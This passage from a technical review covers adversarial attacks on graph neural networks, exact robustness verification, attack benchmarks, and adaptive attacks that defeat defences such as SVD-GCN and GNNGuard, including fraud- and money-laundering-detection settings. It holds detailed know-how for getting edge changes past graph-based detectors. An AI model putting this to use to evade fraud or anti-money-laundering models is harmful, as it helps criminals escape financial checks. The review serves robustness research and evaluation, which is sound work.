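This proof needs large integers as features, because subset-sum is easy when the integers are small. It does not show that the problem is hard for a fixed network with 0-or-1 word features. The budget in the proof also grows with the number of neighbours. For any fixed budget, an exhaustive search takes polynomial time, although Cora-ML has too many candidates for this to help much in practice. For networks that take the maximum over neighbours, the proof requires the network to grow with the problem.

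### An exception for PageRank models

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, found a family of models for which some exact answers are quick to compute. Their main example, π-PPNP, computes class scores for each node from its own features and then mixes the scores of all nodes, using personalised PageRank weights. If $H_{uc}$ is node $u$'s own score for class $c$ and $\pi_{tu}$ is the weight of $u$ in the prediction for target $t$, the lead of class $y$ over class $c$ is

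$$\sum_u \pi_{tu}\,(H_{uy}-H_{uc}).$$

The attacker changes only edges, and only after training, so the scores $H$ are constants and the lead is linear in the PageRank weights.

The weights themselves depend on the edges in a complicated way, but they describe a random walk that starts at the target. Imagine that the walker collects a reward of $H_{uc}-H_{uy}$ at each node $u$. The attacker wants to arrange the edges so that the walker collects as much as possible. If each node has its own limit on changes to its outgoing edges, and there is no total budget, an algorithm called policy iteration finds the best arrangement in polynomial time:

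1. Solve a system of linear equations for the value of each node, which is the reward that a walker starting there can expect on the current graph.
2. At each node, compare the value of every possible neighbour with the average over the current neighbours. Adding an edge to a node above the average helps, as does deleting an edge to a node below it.
3. Go back to the node's original edges and make the flips with the largest differences, up to the node's limit.
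4. Repeat until the choices stop changing.

For example, suppose a node has neighbours with values of 2 and 4, could add one with a value of 5, and has a limit of one flip. The average is 3, so the insertion has a difference of 2 and deleting the neighbour with a value of 2 has a difference of 1. The algorithm makes the insertion, which raises the average to 3.67. If the values stay the same, the differences in the next round are 1.33 and 1.67, so the algorithm withdraws the insertion and makes the deletion. This raises the average to 4, the highest that one flip can achieve, whereas an ordinary greedy attack would have kept the insertion.

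The best flips for a given pair of classes are the same for every target, so with seven classes, 42 runs, one for each ordered pair, are enough to determine whether each node in the graph is safe. A positive worst-case lead over every other class proves that a node is safe. If any of these leads is negative, the run also provides a successful attack. Each run took a few seconds with 10,000 edges open to change.

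Adding a total budget makes the problem NP-hard, because each flip at one node leaves fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that this version includes the known hard problem of choosing $k$ pages to link to a given page so that its PageRank rises as much as possible. For the total-budget version, they relax the problem and compute a lower bound on the lead. A positive bound still proves that the node is safe, but a negative one leaves the node undecided unless the flips in the relaxed solution change the real prediction.

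The polynomial-time result doesn't carry over to an ordinary GCN, which applies ReLU between its two rounds of averaging. The result also relies on directed edges, since an undirected edge would count against the limits of both its nodes. An attacker with no total budget is also very powerful. At one setting in the experiments, the attacker could make changes at every node at the same time, up to one fewer than the node's number of outgoing edges. A node that fails against this attacker may be safe against one limited to five flips in total.

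### Writing the attack as a mixed-integer program

For other models, researchers write the attack as a mixed-integer program, which has linear constraints and both continuous and 0-or-1 variables. General-purpose solvers for such programs have been developed over decades. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for GraphSAGE networks that sum over neighbours.

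Each possible edge gets a variable $a$, which is 1 if the edge is present and 0 otherwise. The program minimises the lead of the predicted class over another class, subject to a limit on the number of flips. This limit is linear, since each edge adds $a$ to the number of flips if it was absent from the original graph and $1-a$ if it was present. The network's layers are harder to express linearly, because a neighbour with the value $x$ contributes $a$ times $x$, and from the second layer onwards both are variables.

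If $x$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, a new variable $z$ can replace the product:

$$l\,a\;\le\; z\;\le\; u\,a,\qquad\qquad x-u(1-a)\;\le\; z\;\le\; x-l(1-a).$$

If $a=0$, the first pair of constraints forces $z$ to be 0, and the second pair allows this. If $a=1$, the second pair forces $z$ to equal $x$. The constraints therefore give the exact product whenever $a$ is 0 or 1.

ReLU needs a similar device. Let $h$ be the input, between $l_h$ and $u_h$, let $y$ be the output, and let $s$ be a 0-or-1 variable that records whether the unit is active:

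$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge h,\qquad y\le h-l_h(1-s),\qquad y\le u_h\,s.$$

Setting $s=0$ gives $y=0$, and setting $s=1$ gives $y=h$.

The solver then uses branch and bound. It first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values and finds the smallest possible lead. If this is positive, no attack exists. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable, such as one edge, and splits the problem into a branch where the edge is present and one where it is absent. It discards a branch when the smallest lead there is positive, and stops the search if it finds a real graph with a negative lead.

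This relaxed problem is linear, unlike the one in PGD, so the solver finds its global optimum. No graph in that branch can have a lead smaller than this optimum.

### Why tighter bounds help

The constraints are exact for whole edges but loose for fractional ones, and wider bounds $l$ and $u$ make them looser. If $x=1$ and $a=0.5$, the true product is 0.5, but bounds of −10 and 10 let $z$ take any value from −4 to 5. Bounds of 0 and 2 allow only values from 0 to 1. With the wider bounds, the relaxed problem can contain large negative contributions that no real graph could produce, and the solver has to split many more branches to rule them out. Tight bounds can also determine in advance whether a ReLU is active. If $l_h$ is positive, the unit is always active and $s$ has only one possible value.

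Hojny and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by taking the attacker's budget into account. Suppose a node sums over five neighbours with values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker can only delete edges. Without a budget, the attacker could delete all five edges, so the lower bound is 0. With a budget of two deletions, the lowest possible sum is $1+2+3=6$. Static tightening calculates these bounds once at the start, while aggressive tightening recalculates them within each branch. If a branch has already deleted the neighbour with the value 1, only one deletion is left, and the lower bound rises to $2+3+4=9$.

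The experiments used two sets of small graphs, the ENZYMES proteins and the MUTAG molecules, and allowed edge additions and deletions. The networks had three message-passing layers with 16 hidden values per node, and the solver had two hours per graph. With the open-source solver SCIP, static tightening cut the average time from 606 to 231 seconds on ENZYMES and from 680 to 196 seconds on MUTAG. Aggressive tightening was slightly slower than static tightening overall but 29% faster on average for the 44 MUTAG cases that were safe. Good bounds matter most for safe graphs because the solver has to rule out every branch. With the commercial solver Gurobi, static tightening slowed the search on MUTAG, where most graphs are vulnerable and the solver only needs to find one attack.

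About 60% of the ENZYMES cases were safe, but the per-node budget in the main tests was strict. It allowed two changes at a node with the highest degree in the graph, one change at a node with one neighbour fewer, and none at any other node.

Exact solvers can also return wrong answers. SCIP and Gurobi gave conflicting results for some graphs, and Hojny and colleagues left these out. Their counts imply that they excluded 85 of 6,000 ENZYMES cases and 291 of 1,880 MUTAG cases (15%). Lu and colleagues later avoided the Gurobi version because it could report that no attack existed when one did. A user can check a claimed attack by running the network on it, but a claimed proof that no attack exists is only as reliable as the solver, unless the solver also produces a record that another program can check.

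### What exact verifiers can solve

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) introduced GNNev, a verifier that also handles networks that take the mean or the maximum over neighbours. GNNev starts with only the last layer of the network and uses bounds in place of the earlier layers. If no attack is possible even under these loose bounds, the prediction is safe and the search ends. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and tries again. Adding layers only when needed saves a lot of work on large graphs, where each extra layer brings in many more nodes.

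Liu and colleagues used three-layer networks with 32 hidden values per node and a limit of 300 seconds per case. The table shows the share of cases in which GNNev determined whether an attack could succeed, when the network summed over neighbours, the attacker could only delete edges, and the search considered one wrong class.

| Deletions allowed | Cora | CiteSeer | MUTAG | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
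| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.9% | 79% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 72% | 35% |
| 50 | 100% | 99.5% | 72% | 91% |

The citation graphs are easy because a paper has few citations and deletions cannot bring in new nodes. On ENZYMES, the middle budgets are the hardest, because one deletion leaves little to search, and with 50 deletions an attack almost always exists and is quick to find. Only 2 of the 544 graphs that GNNev settled at a budget of 50 were safe. With five deletions, it settled 152 of 600 graphs, while the earlier program by Hojny and colleagues settled 35 within the same time limit.

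GNNev can also handle added edges, but only from a list that the user supplies. For the citation graphs, Liu and colleagues listed one absent edge into each node, chosen at random. A proof of safety against that list does not cover the millions of other edges an attacker could add.

Lu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose solver may not be necessary. Their program, RobLight, branches over edges itself. In each branch, it runs the network on the allowed graph closest to the original to check whether that graph is already a successful attack. If it isn't, RobLight computes bounds on the class scores. If the bounds don't rule out an attack, it picks an undecided edge, preferably one close to the target, and tries flipping it first. Both checks are fast, and after each decision RobLight updates only the nodes that the edge can affect.

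RobLight settled 10,826 of 10,832 cases on Cora within 300 seconds each, while GNNev settled 8,122. These tests used four layers, budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and only edge deletions. On the small graphs, Lu and colleagues also allowed additions, and RobLight settled 94% of ENZYMES cases within 600 seconds, compared with 19% for the SCIP version of the earlier program. But RobLight handles only edge changes and, as Liu and colleagues point out, doesn't produce the checkable records that mixed-integer solvers can.

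This speed allowed Lu and colleagues to find the exact number of deletions each prediction withstands. The table shows how many deletions it takes to change a prediction in a four-layer network that sums over neighbours. Texas is a small heterophilic graph.

| Deletions needed | Cora | CiteSeer | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 521 | 77 |
| 2 | 349 | 206 | 31 |
| 3 | 172 | 87 | 9 |
| 4 or more | 143 | 84 | 5 |
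| Safe throughout the search | 1,447 | 2,388 | 61 |
| Undecided after 600 seconds | 17 | 26 | 0 |

Deleting one edge is enough to change the prediction for 21% of the nodes in Cora and 42% of those in Texas. More than half of Cora's predictions stay the same under every set of deletions in the search, but an attacker who can add edges might still change them.

All these networks are small. Lu and colleagues know of no exact results for networks with more than four layers or more than 32 hidden values per node.

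### Certificates for features

When the edges are fixed, a message-passing layer behaves like an ordinary neural-network layer with known weights, so researchers can use methods developed for other networks. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann used a convex relaxation to certify GCN predictions against changes to binary features.

A relaxed certificate in effect stops after the first step of branch and bound. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3 and is currently 0. The true output is 0, but if $s$ can be fractional, the constraints above allow any output up to 0.75. The relaxation may therefore find a negative lead that no real change could produce. An exact solver would split the problem and rule this out. A relaxed certificate leaves the node undecided, but it takes much less computation.

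GNNev can determine exactly whether changing node features, including continuous ones, can change a prediction. Liu and colleagues used it on a graph neural network that detects fraudulent Amazon users by averaging over neighbours. One feature is the length of the username, which a user can easily change. Varying only this feature, between 1 and 10, was enough to change the prediction for 29.1% of the tested nodes. For some other single features, the share was as high as 75.8%.

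### Certificates as a guide for attackers

The budget-allocation attack by Wang, Pang and Dong favours nodes whose certificates cover few flips, but these are not always the easiest nodes to attack. Suppose a certificate covers one flip at node $a$ and two at node $b$, but changing the predictions takes five flips at $a$ and three at $b$. An attacker with three flips who follows the certificates will spend them on $a$ and fail. With exact figures like RobLight's, the attacker would choose $b$. Even exact figures might not give the best plan for a global attack, in which one flip can change several predictions. EvA instead attacks the certificates themselves.

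### How far heuristic attacks fall short

None of these four papers runs a published attack such as Nettack or PR-BCD on the same model and budget as an exact verifier, so they don't measure how many vulnerable nodes such attacks miss. The comparison would be straightforward for deletions. On Cora, for example, 580 predictions can each be changed by a single deletion, and a researcher could count how many of them a heuristic attack also changes.

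The closest existing measurement of how much heuristic attacks miss is the exhaustive search by Dai and colleagues over single deletions on Cora. Their heuristic attacks came within a percentage point of the exhaustive result, so they missed very little with this budget. RobLight's results are consistent with this, since its simple check quickly found an attack for most of the vulnerable nodes, even with budgets of up to ten deletions.

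For larger shared budgets, EvA's results on Cora-ML show that PR-BCD missed a lot of possible damage, but nobody yet knows how much EvA missed. EvA's search covers additions across the whole graph and many targets at once, whereas the exact results for citation graphs cover one target at a time, with deletions or a short list of additions.

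## How strong the attacks are under fair tests

Most attack papers report results on a few small graphs, each with its own choice of victim models, targets and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. Ngo and colleagues later addressed part of this problem by running existing attacks under one set of rules, and Mujkanovic and colleagues addressed another part by designing new attacks for each defence they tested.

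### One set of rules for seven attacks

Ngo and colleagues compared six published attacks (Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack) with their own simple baseline, L1D-RND. They tested these on nine defended models and on four ordinary networks (GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA) that differ in how they combine neighbours' values. The six graphs were the homophilic citation networks Cora, Citeseer and PubMed; Chameleon and Squirrel, which are heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages; and ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers.

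The test for each graph and victim works as follows:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.
2. Train the victim with many combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Keep the combination that is most accurate on the validation nodes of the clean graph.
3. Pick 50 test nodes that the victim classifies correctly: the 10 with the most neighbours, the 10 with the fewest, the 10 with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest, and 10 at random.
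4. Attack each target separately with one to five edge flips, computed on a surrogate model.
5. Check the prediction with the trained victim (evasion), then retrain the victim on the changed graph and check again (poisoning).

Each figure normally covers 750 attacked targets, across five splits with three training runs per split. Of the 453,461 training runs in total, 354,501 were for choosing the models' settings rather than testing attacks.

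Earlier papers often attacked a victim model with fixed settings, but tuning the victim changed the misclassification rate by about 5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 19. On Cora, all six published attacks came within 6 points of one another when they made one flip against a GCN. Tuning the victim differently could therefore reverse the ranking without any change to the attacks.

Ngo and colleagues found other weaknesses in the original evaluations. The Nettack evaluation covered only one graph neural network, GCN, and gave no standard deviations. The PR-BCD evaluation did not include a comparison with Nettack or FGA, and the GOttack evaluation used a single split of the data. GOttack came first in its own paper, but in the benchmark it came second to Nettack against defended models on homophilic graphs.

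### Which attacks did best

The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after one flip, in the evasion setting.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 21.9 | 24.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 44.0 | 47.7 |
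| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 23.5 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 23.5 | 13.3 |

On the three citation networks, most differences between the published attacks are no larger than the variation between runs, which seems to be about three to seven points. Nettack leads more clearly with two to five flips. It had the highest rate in 36 of 48 evasion tests on undefended models. In poisoning, it had an average rank of 1.65 over all budgets, and FGA came second with 3.23.

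PR-BCD did well against GCNs, the type of model it also used as its surrogate, but did worse than FGA against the other three networks. This suggests that its changes to the graph are more specific to the model it searches on.

Poisoning was somewhat more effective than evasion. With one flip, Nettack's average rate on the citation networks rose from 27.8% under evasion to 32.5% under poisoning, although it fell slightly on PubMed. Part of the rise may come from retraining rather than the attack, because the targets include ten that the victim model only just classified correctly, and a new training run could get some of those wrong even on the clean graph.

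The ranking was very different on the heterophilic graphs. Against undefended models, FGA had the best average rank (1.92), L1D-RND came second (2.33), and Nettack dropped to second worst (5.48). L1D-RND was weak against the GCN in the table, so its high rank comes from other victim models and budgets. Its success rate on Squirrel also varied widely between runs, with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 33 points.

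The paper does not explain Nettack's collapse. GOttack, which uses the same score as Nettack, was also weak. Using a linear surrogate can't be the only reason, because SGA also relies on one and did far better. An evaluation on citation networks alone would have missed the collapse.

The first flip did more damage on heterophilic graphs, with an average misclassification rate of 34.0% over all attacks and undefended models, compared with 27.8% on homophilic ones. With five flips, the average was higher on homophilic graphs, at 52.2% compared with 46.9% on heterophilic ones.

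#### The larger citation graph

On ogbn-arxiv, only L1D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA completed the tests, and only against GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack took about 21 minutes to make one flip at one target, so 50 targets would take 17 hours at one flip each. The researchers had set a limit of 120 hours. SGA needed about half a second per target after training its surrogate. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified in evasion, from three runs on a single split.

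| Attack | GCN, 1 flip | GCN, 5 flips | GraphSAGE, 1 flip | GraphSAGE, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 16.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 34.7 |
| PR-BCD | 23.3 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| SGA | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 71.3 |

SGA performed best at every budget, in both poisoning and evasion. But in earlier targeted tests by Geisler and colleagues on the same graph, PR-BCD did far better than SGA. PR-BCD had the victim model's gradients in those tests, while in the benchmark it had to use a surrogate. Its advantage may therefore depend on full access to the victim, although the two studies also used different budgets and targets.

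### Well-connected targets and the size of the budget

In 2018, Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy on targets with 100 or more neighbours from 100% to 5%. In the benchmark, undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets. However, the 2018 attacker could flip as many edges as the target had neighbours, plus two. For a target with 100 neighbours, that is 102 flips, compared with at most five in the benchmark.

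In a simple model, a node with $n$ neighbours is classified by the sum of its own score and theirs. Suppose all of these scores are +1 and the attacker can link the node to others that score −1. The total starts at $n+1$, and each edge flip lowers it by one, whether it deletes a link to a neighbour or adds a link to a −1 node. The attacker therefore needs $n+2$ flips to make the total negative, in any possible mixture of deletions and additions.

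In this model, the 2018 budget is always just large enough to change the prediction, however many neighbours the target has. With five flips, the attacker can change it only for nodes with three neighbours or fewer. Real attacks can succeed with fewer flips than the model predicts, because some neighbours already push the prediction towards the wrong class and a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links, but the number of flips needed still rises with the number of neighbours.

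Mujkanovic and colleagues tested this more directly by choosing targets with between 1 and 25 neighbours and setting each budget as a percentage of the target's degree. The success rate then did not depend on degree. One flip succeeded against the same share of one-neighbour targets as five flips did against five-neighbour targets.

Under the benchmark's fixed budgets, nodes with more neighbours were much less vulnerable. On Cora, undefended models attacked with Nettack, FGA or PR-BCD misclassified an average of 88% of nodes with one neighbour, 61% of those with five, 31% of those with ten and 6% of those with fourteen.

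Other differences in the set-up probably widen the gap between the two results:

- **Attacks and victims.** The 2018 figure is for Nettack against a GCN. The benchmark's range comes from seven attacks, including its simple baseline, against four kinds of network.
- **Tuning.** The benchmark's victims had settings chosen on validation data, while the 2018 paper doesn't make clear how its authors chose theirs.
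- **Choice of targets.** The benchmark includes the ten best-connected nodes in every run. Zügner and colleagues chose targets by margin and at random, so their result for nodes with 100 or more neighbours probably rests on few cases.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that ignoring degree in evaluations overstates how fragile graph neural networks are. Adding degree to the rule for selecting targets lowered misclassification rates by about 10 percentage points on average, and by 15 on PubMed. But the new sample isn't representative either. Ten of the 50 targets are hubs, although ten nodes are less than 0.4% of Cora, where the average paper has fewer than four neighbours. An average over the 50 targets is useful for comparing attacks, but it doesn't estimate how many nodes in the graph are vulnerable.

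The fairer budget depends on what limits the attacker. If every false link costs money or risks discovery, a fixed budget makes sense, and well-connected nodes really are safer. A budget that grows with degree is suited to measuring how large a share of its neighbourhood a node can lose before its prediction changes.

### A baseline with almost no search

L1D-RND chooses edges by a rule that involves no model, gradients or class labels. For each flip, it decides at random whether to add or remove an edge:

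- **To add an edge,** it draws a random sample of nodes that have no link to the target and links the target to the one with the most neighbours.
- **To remove an edge,** it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the highest influence score. This score adds up the sizes of all feature values at a node and its neighbours. For word features, it is simply a count of words.

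With one flip per target, L1D-RND took 0.17 seconds to attack 50 nodes in Cora, and Nettack took 19.7 seconds.

Against undefended models on homophilic graphs, L1D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks. In the table above, the optimised attacks fooled a GCN about twice as often as L1D-RND did on Cora, and about three times as often on PubMed. We would expect this because the GCN's normalisation gives little weight to a new neighbour that already has many links.

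Against defended models, the results were much closer. Ngo and colleagues report that L1D-RND had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings on homophilic graphs and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Each set of 45 covers three graphs, five budgets and three of the nine defended models.

Most of these successes were probably against a single defence, GRAND, where L1D-RND was the best attack in 26 of 30 tests. GRAND randomly drops some nodes' features during training, averages features over several steps through the graph, and trains the model to give consistent answers. L1D-RND came last every time against GCN-Jaccard, which removes edges between papers with too few words in common. Nettack still had the best average rank across the defences.

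The researchers suggest two reasons for the baseline's success. Linking a target to a hub may distort the information the target receives, and defences built to resist optimised attacks may not protect against such a simple pattern. Their tests support the idea that hubs matter. L1D-RND beat purely random flips in 84% of settings, by an average of 5 points, and a version that only added edges was often stronger than the full method.

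They also argue that the result calls into question how much the sophisticated attacks have gained. This seems right for attackers who don't know which defence they face. But the published attacks in these tests searched for changes that would harm a surrogate, either a GCN or a linear model, and those changes were then used against a different victim. Searching harder on the surrogate can't correct for that difference, so a rule of thumb that ignores the surrogate may do just as well.

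The comparison therefore doesn't show that optimisation is useless against defended models. To test that, a researcher has to run the search on the defended model itself.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues collected 49 published defences, sorted them by how they work, and picked seven to represent the main types before running any experiments. Their attacks were adaptive and assumed full knowledge of the data, the model's parameters and the defence. For comparison, they also tested each defence against changes computed on an ordinary GCN, as most defence papers had done.

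They gave each defence a fair chance by tuning it to be more robust without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They also tuned an undefended GCN in the same way, which gave the defences a stronger baseline to beat.

The score for a global attack is based on a plot of accuracy against the attacker's budget. It is the area between the model's line and the line for a network that ignores edges, up to the budget at which the two meet. A score of 0% means the model is no better than the network that ignores edges, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For attacks on single targets, the score is the ordinary area under the curve.

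On Cora-ML, the adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and the results on Citeseer were similar. Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, and it was smaller than their original papers reported.

The comparison may still overstate how robust the defences are. Many researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, whereas the adaptive attacks were new, so stronger adaptive attacks may exist.

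#### How the filters failed

The clearest failure was SVD-GCN, a 2020 defence by Entezari and colleagues. It approximates the adjacency matrix using only the largest singular values, which removes most of Nettack's changes, but an adaptive attacker can look for edges that the approximation keeps.

The difficulty is that the gradient through the approximation is unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided it by estimating how much of each edge flip the approximation would keep. If $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the main eigenvectors of the clean adjacency matrix, the estimated weight of a flip between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

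$$W_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2},\qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^{\mathsf T}.$$

The value $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1, and is large for nodes with large entries in the main eigenvectors. These nodes tend to be hubs. The approximation keeps about 60% of a new edge between two hubs with values of 0.7 and 0.5, but only 5% of one between two nodes with values of 0.05. The search multiplies each flip by its weight, so it stops using its budget on edges that the defence would remove. The final test uses the original defence instead of the approximation.

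In global attacks on Cora-ML, this reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in the other. The budgets were 2.5% of the edges for poisoning and 5% for evasion. With seven classes, 9% is worse than random guessing. The successful changes mostly connected hubs to each other, whereas attacks on an ordinary GCN tend to favour nodes with few neighbours.

Jaccard-GCN, the same kind of filter as GCN-Jaccard in the benchmark, was even easier to get around. The attacker only had to avoid edges that the filter would delete. Developing a first working attack took about half an hour, compared with three days for SVD-GCN.

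For ProGNN, the researchers had to combine the attack on several copies of the model, described earlier, with two other techniques. They left a slow part of the training out of the search and started from changes that had already worked against a GCN.

#### Which searches worked

For single targets, the most effective attack was usually a greedy search with exact scores. At each step, it tried every edge flip at the target or one of its neighbours, ran the defended model on each result, and kept the most harmful flip. It needed no gradients and adapted automatically to each defence. PGD and Nettack were more effective against only some defences.

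For global attacks, PGD was usually best in evasion and the meta-gradient attacks in poisoning. Margin-based losses again outperformed cross-entropy in almost every case.

The attacks transferred only partly between defences. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the changes that damaged a model most were those computed on that model. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their changed graphs as a quick test for new defences, but warned that passing it proves little. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the test had left out the graphs made to attack it.

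A smaller experiment suggests that the problem extends to larger graphs. On the arXiv citation graph, a filter based on the similarity of continuous features gave some protection against changes transferred from a GCN. Under an adaptive PR-BCD attack, it did slightly worse than no defence, though this result comes from a single training run.

### Why GNNGuard looked strong in the benchmark

Four defences appear in both studies. The table shows their misclassification rates in the benchmark, averaged over all seven attacks on the homophilic graphs. RobustGCN is a network that represents nodes as probability distributions instead of fixed values.

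| Victim | 1 flip | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended networks | 27.8% | 52.2% |
| RobustGCN | 28.8% | 55.6% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| GRAND | 20.3% | 40.9% |
| GNNGuard | 5.5% | 17.6% |

The studies largely agree about RobustGCN, GCN-Jaccard and GRAND. The first two gave little or no protection even against attacks not adapted to them, and GRAND helped somewhat. The studies agree less about GNNGuard. It was by far the best defence in the benchmark, but Mujkanovic and colleagues do not count it among the defences that kept an advantage under adaptive attack.

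GNNGuard's design probably explains the difference. In each layer, it removes edges between nodes whose values have a cosine similarity below 0.1, and reduces the weight of other edges according to how dissimilar their endpoints are. Attacks computed on a GCN tend to link the target to very dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard removes those edges.

The adaptive attacks on GNNGuard instead linked nodes with very similar features, and relied more on deleting edges. To find these attacks, the researchers had to alter the model used in the search so that the filter no longer blocked the gradients of candidate edges. They also increased a small constant to avoid numerical errors. Without such alterations, a gradient search could fail because of how GNNGuard is programmed, even if harmful edges exist.

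Ngo and colleagues tested one adaptive attack, a version of PR-BCD that searched on the defended model, and found only marginal differences from the ordinary version. This was still a standard attack. They deliberately left out attacks redesigned to get around the defence, because they wanted to study a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's method.

The results are therefore compatible. GNNGuard is a good defence against someone who attacks a typical GCN and hopes the changes transfer, but it is much less reliable if the attacker knows or guesses that the victim filters edges by similarity. Such filtering is a common and well-publicised defence.

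The benchmark's measure can also make a model look better than it is. It counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so errors on the clean graph don't count against the model. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every edge, and no attack changed any prediction. A network that never used the edges would do equally well on this measure, but would score zero on the scale that Mujkanovic and colleagues used for global attacks.

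### Models that have already seen the test graph

The evasion results in both studies come from transductive tests, in which the victim trains on the whole clean graph, including the test nodes and their edges. The attacker then changes that same graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues argued in their 2023 paper on adversarial training that a model could be perfectly robust in such a test by memorising the clean graph.

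For example, a defender could run the trained model once on the clean graph, store its prediction for every node, and return the stored predictions from then on. No edge flip could change them, and accuracy would stay the same. But the model would not have learned to recognise or withstand a false edge, and the stored predictions would not cover new nodes.

A defence can benefit from the same effect without explicitly storing anything. In self-training, a model predicts the classes of unlabelled nodes and then trains on its own predictions. If those nodes include the test nodes, the second round trains the model to repeat its predictions on the clean graph. Earlier work reported gains from adversarial training against edge changes, which Mujkanovic and colleagues attribute to additional techniques such as self-training.

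A better test withholds the test nodes and all their edges until after training. The attacker's changes are already in place when these nodes are added, so the model cannot have memorised a clean version of them. This is also closer to how a bank or a social network would use a model to assess new accounts.

The objection does not apply to poisoning, because the victim model is never trained on the clean graph. This also makes adversarial training an awkward defence, since the defender can train only on variations of a graph the attacker has already changed. Doing so might even reinforce the attack.

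Memorisation seems to matter little for an ordinary GCN. In experiments by Erdogan and colleagues on Cora, evasion attacks did nearly as much damage when the test nodes were added after training as when they were in the graph from the start. Memorisation is a greater concern for defences with more flexible training.

In one benchmark, RUNG, a defence that limits the influence of neighbours with very different values, misclassified 1.5% of nodes on heterophilic graphs under evasion attacks and 13.0% under poisoning attacks. The extra errors under poisoning might mean that RUNG had relied on memorising the clean graph, but they could also come from training on poisoned data or from the randomness of retraining. Testing on unseen nodes would help separate these explanations.

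### Who could make these changes

Most of these attacks allow the attacker to add or remove any edge attached to the target node. In a citation network, however, authors control only the citations in their own papers. On a social network, a user can follow almost anyone but needs the other person's agreement to form a mutual friendship. An attack that mostly adds links from an account the attacker controls is therefore much easier to carry out than one that changes the links around a stranger's account.

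The edges L1D-RND adds are perhaps the most realistic in the benchmark, since anyone can cite a famous paper or follow a popular account. The other attacks also need enough of the graph and its class labels to train a surrogate model. An outsider might collect public citations, but a bank's records of payments and known fraudsters would be much harder to get.

In Heijmans and colleagues' study of financial crime, the attacker has even more information. He knows the model's design and parameters, the whole payment network, and the correct labels. He can redirect any payments within the budget to new receivers, including payments between strangers. The researchers acknowledge that real criminals may not have this knowledge or control, and present the results as a worst case.

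The study gives the attacker more power than a real money launderer would have. A launderer can choose where his own payments go, but he cannot redirect someone else's salary, and he is unlikely to know which accounts the bank has marked as suspicious.

In other respects, the study gives the attacker too little freedom. Heijmans and colleagues note that criminals split large transfers into smaller ones, pass money through intermediaries, and time payments to stay below reporting thresholds. The attack in the study can only redirect payments, so it cannot split them. A model that withstands this attack would also withstand a weaker attacker who only redirects payments, but it might still fail against one who splits them.

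The study's restricted test let the attacker redirect only illegal payments, which is closer to what a criminal could do. Attacks with small budgets did little damage in this test, even though the attacker knew the model.
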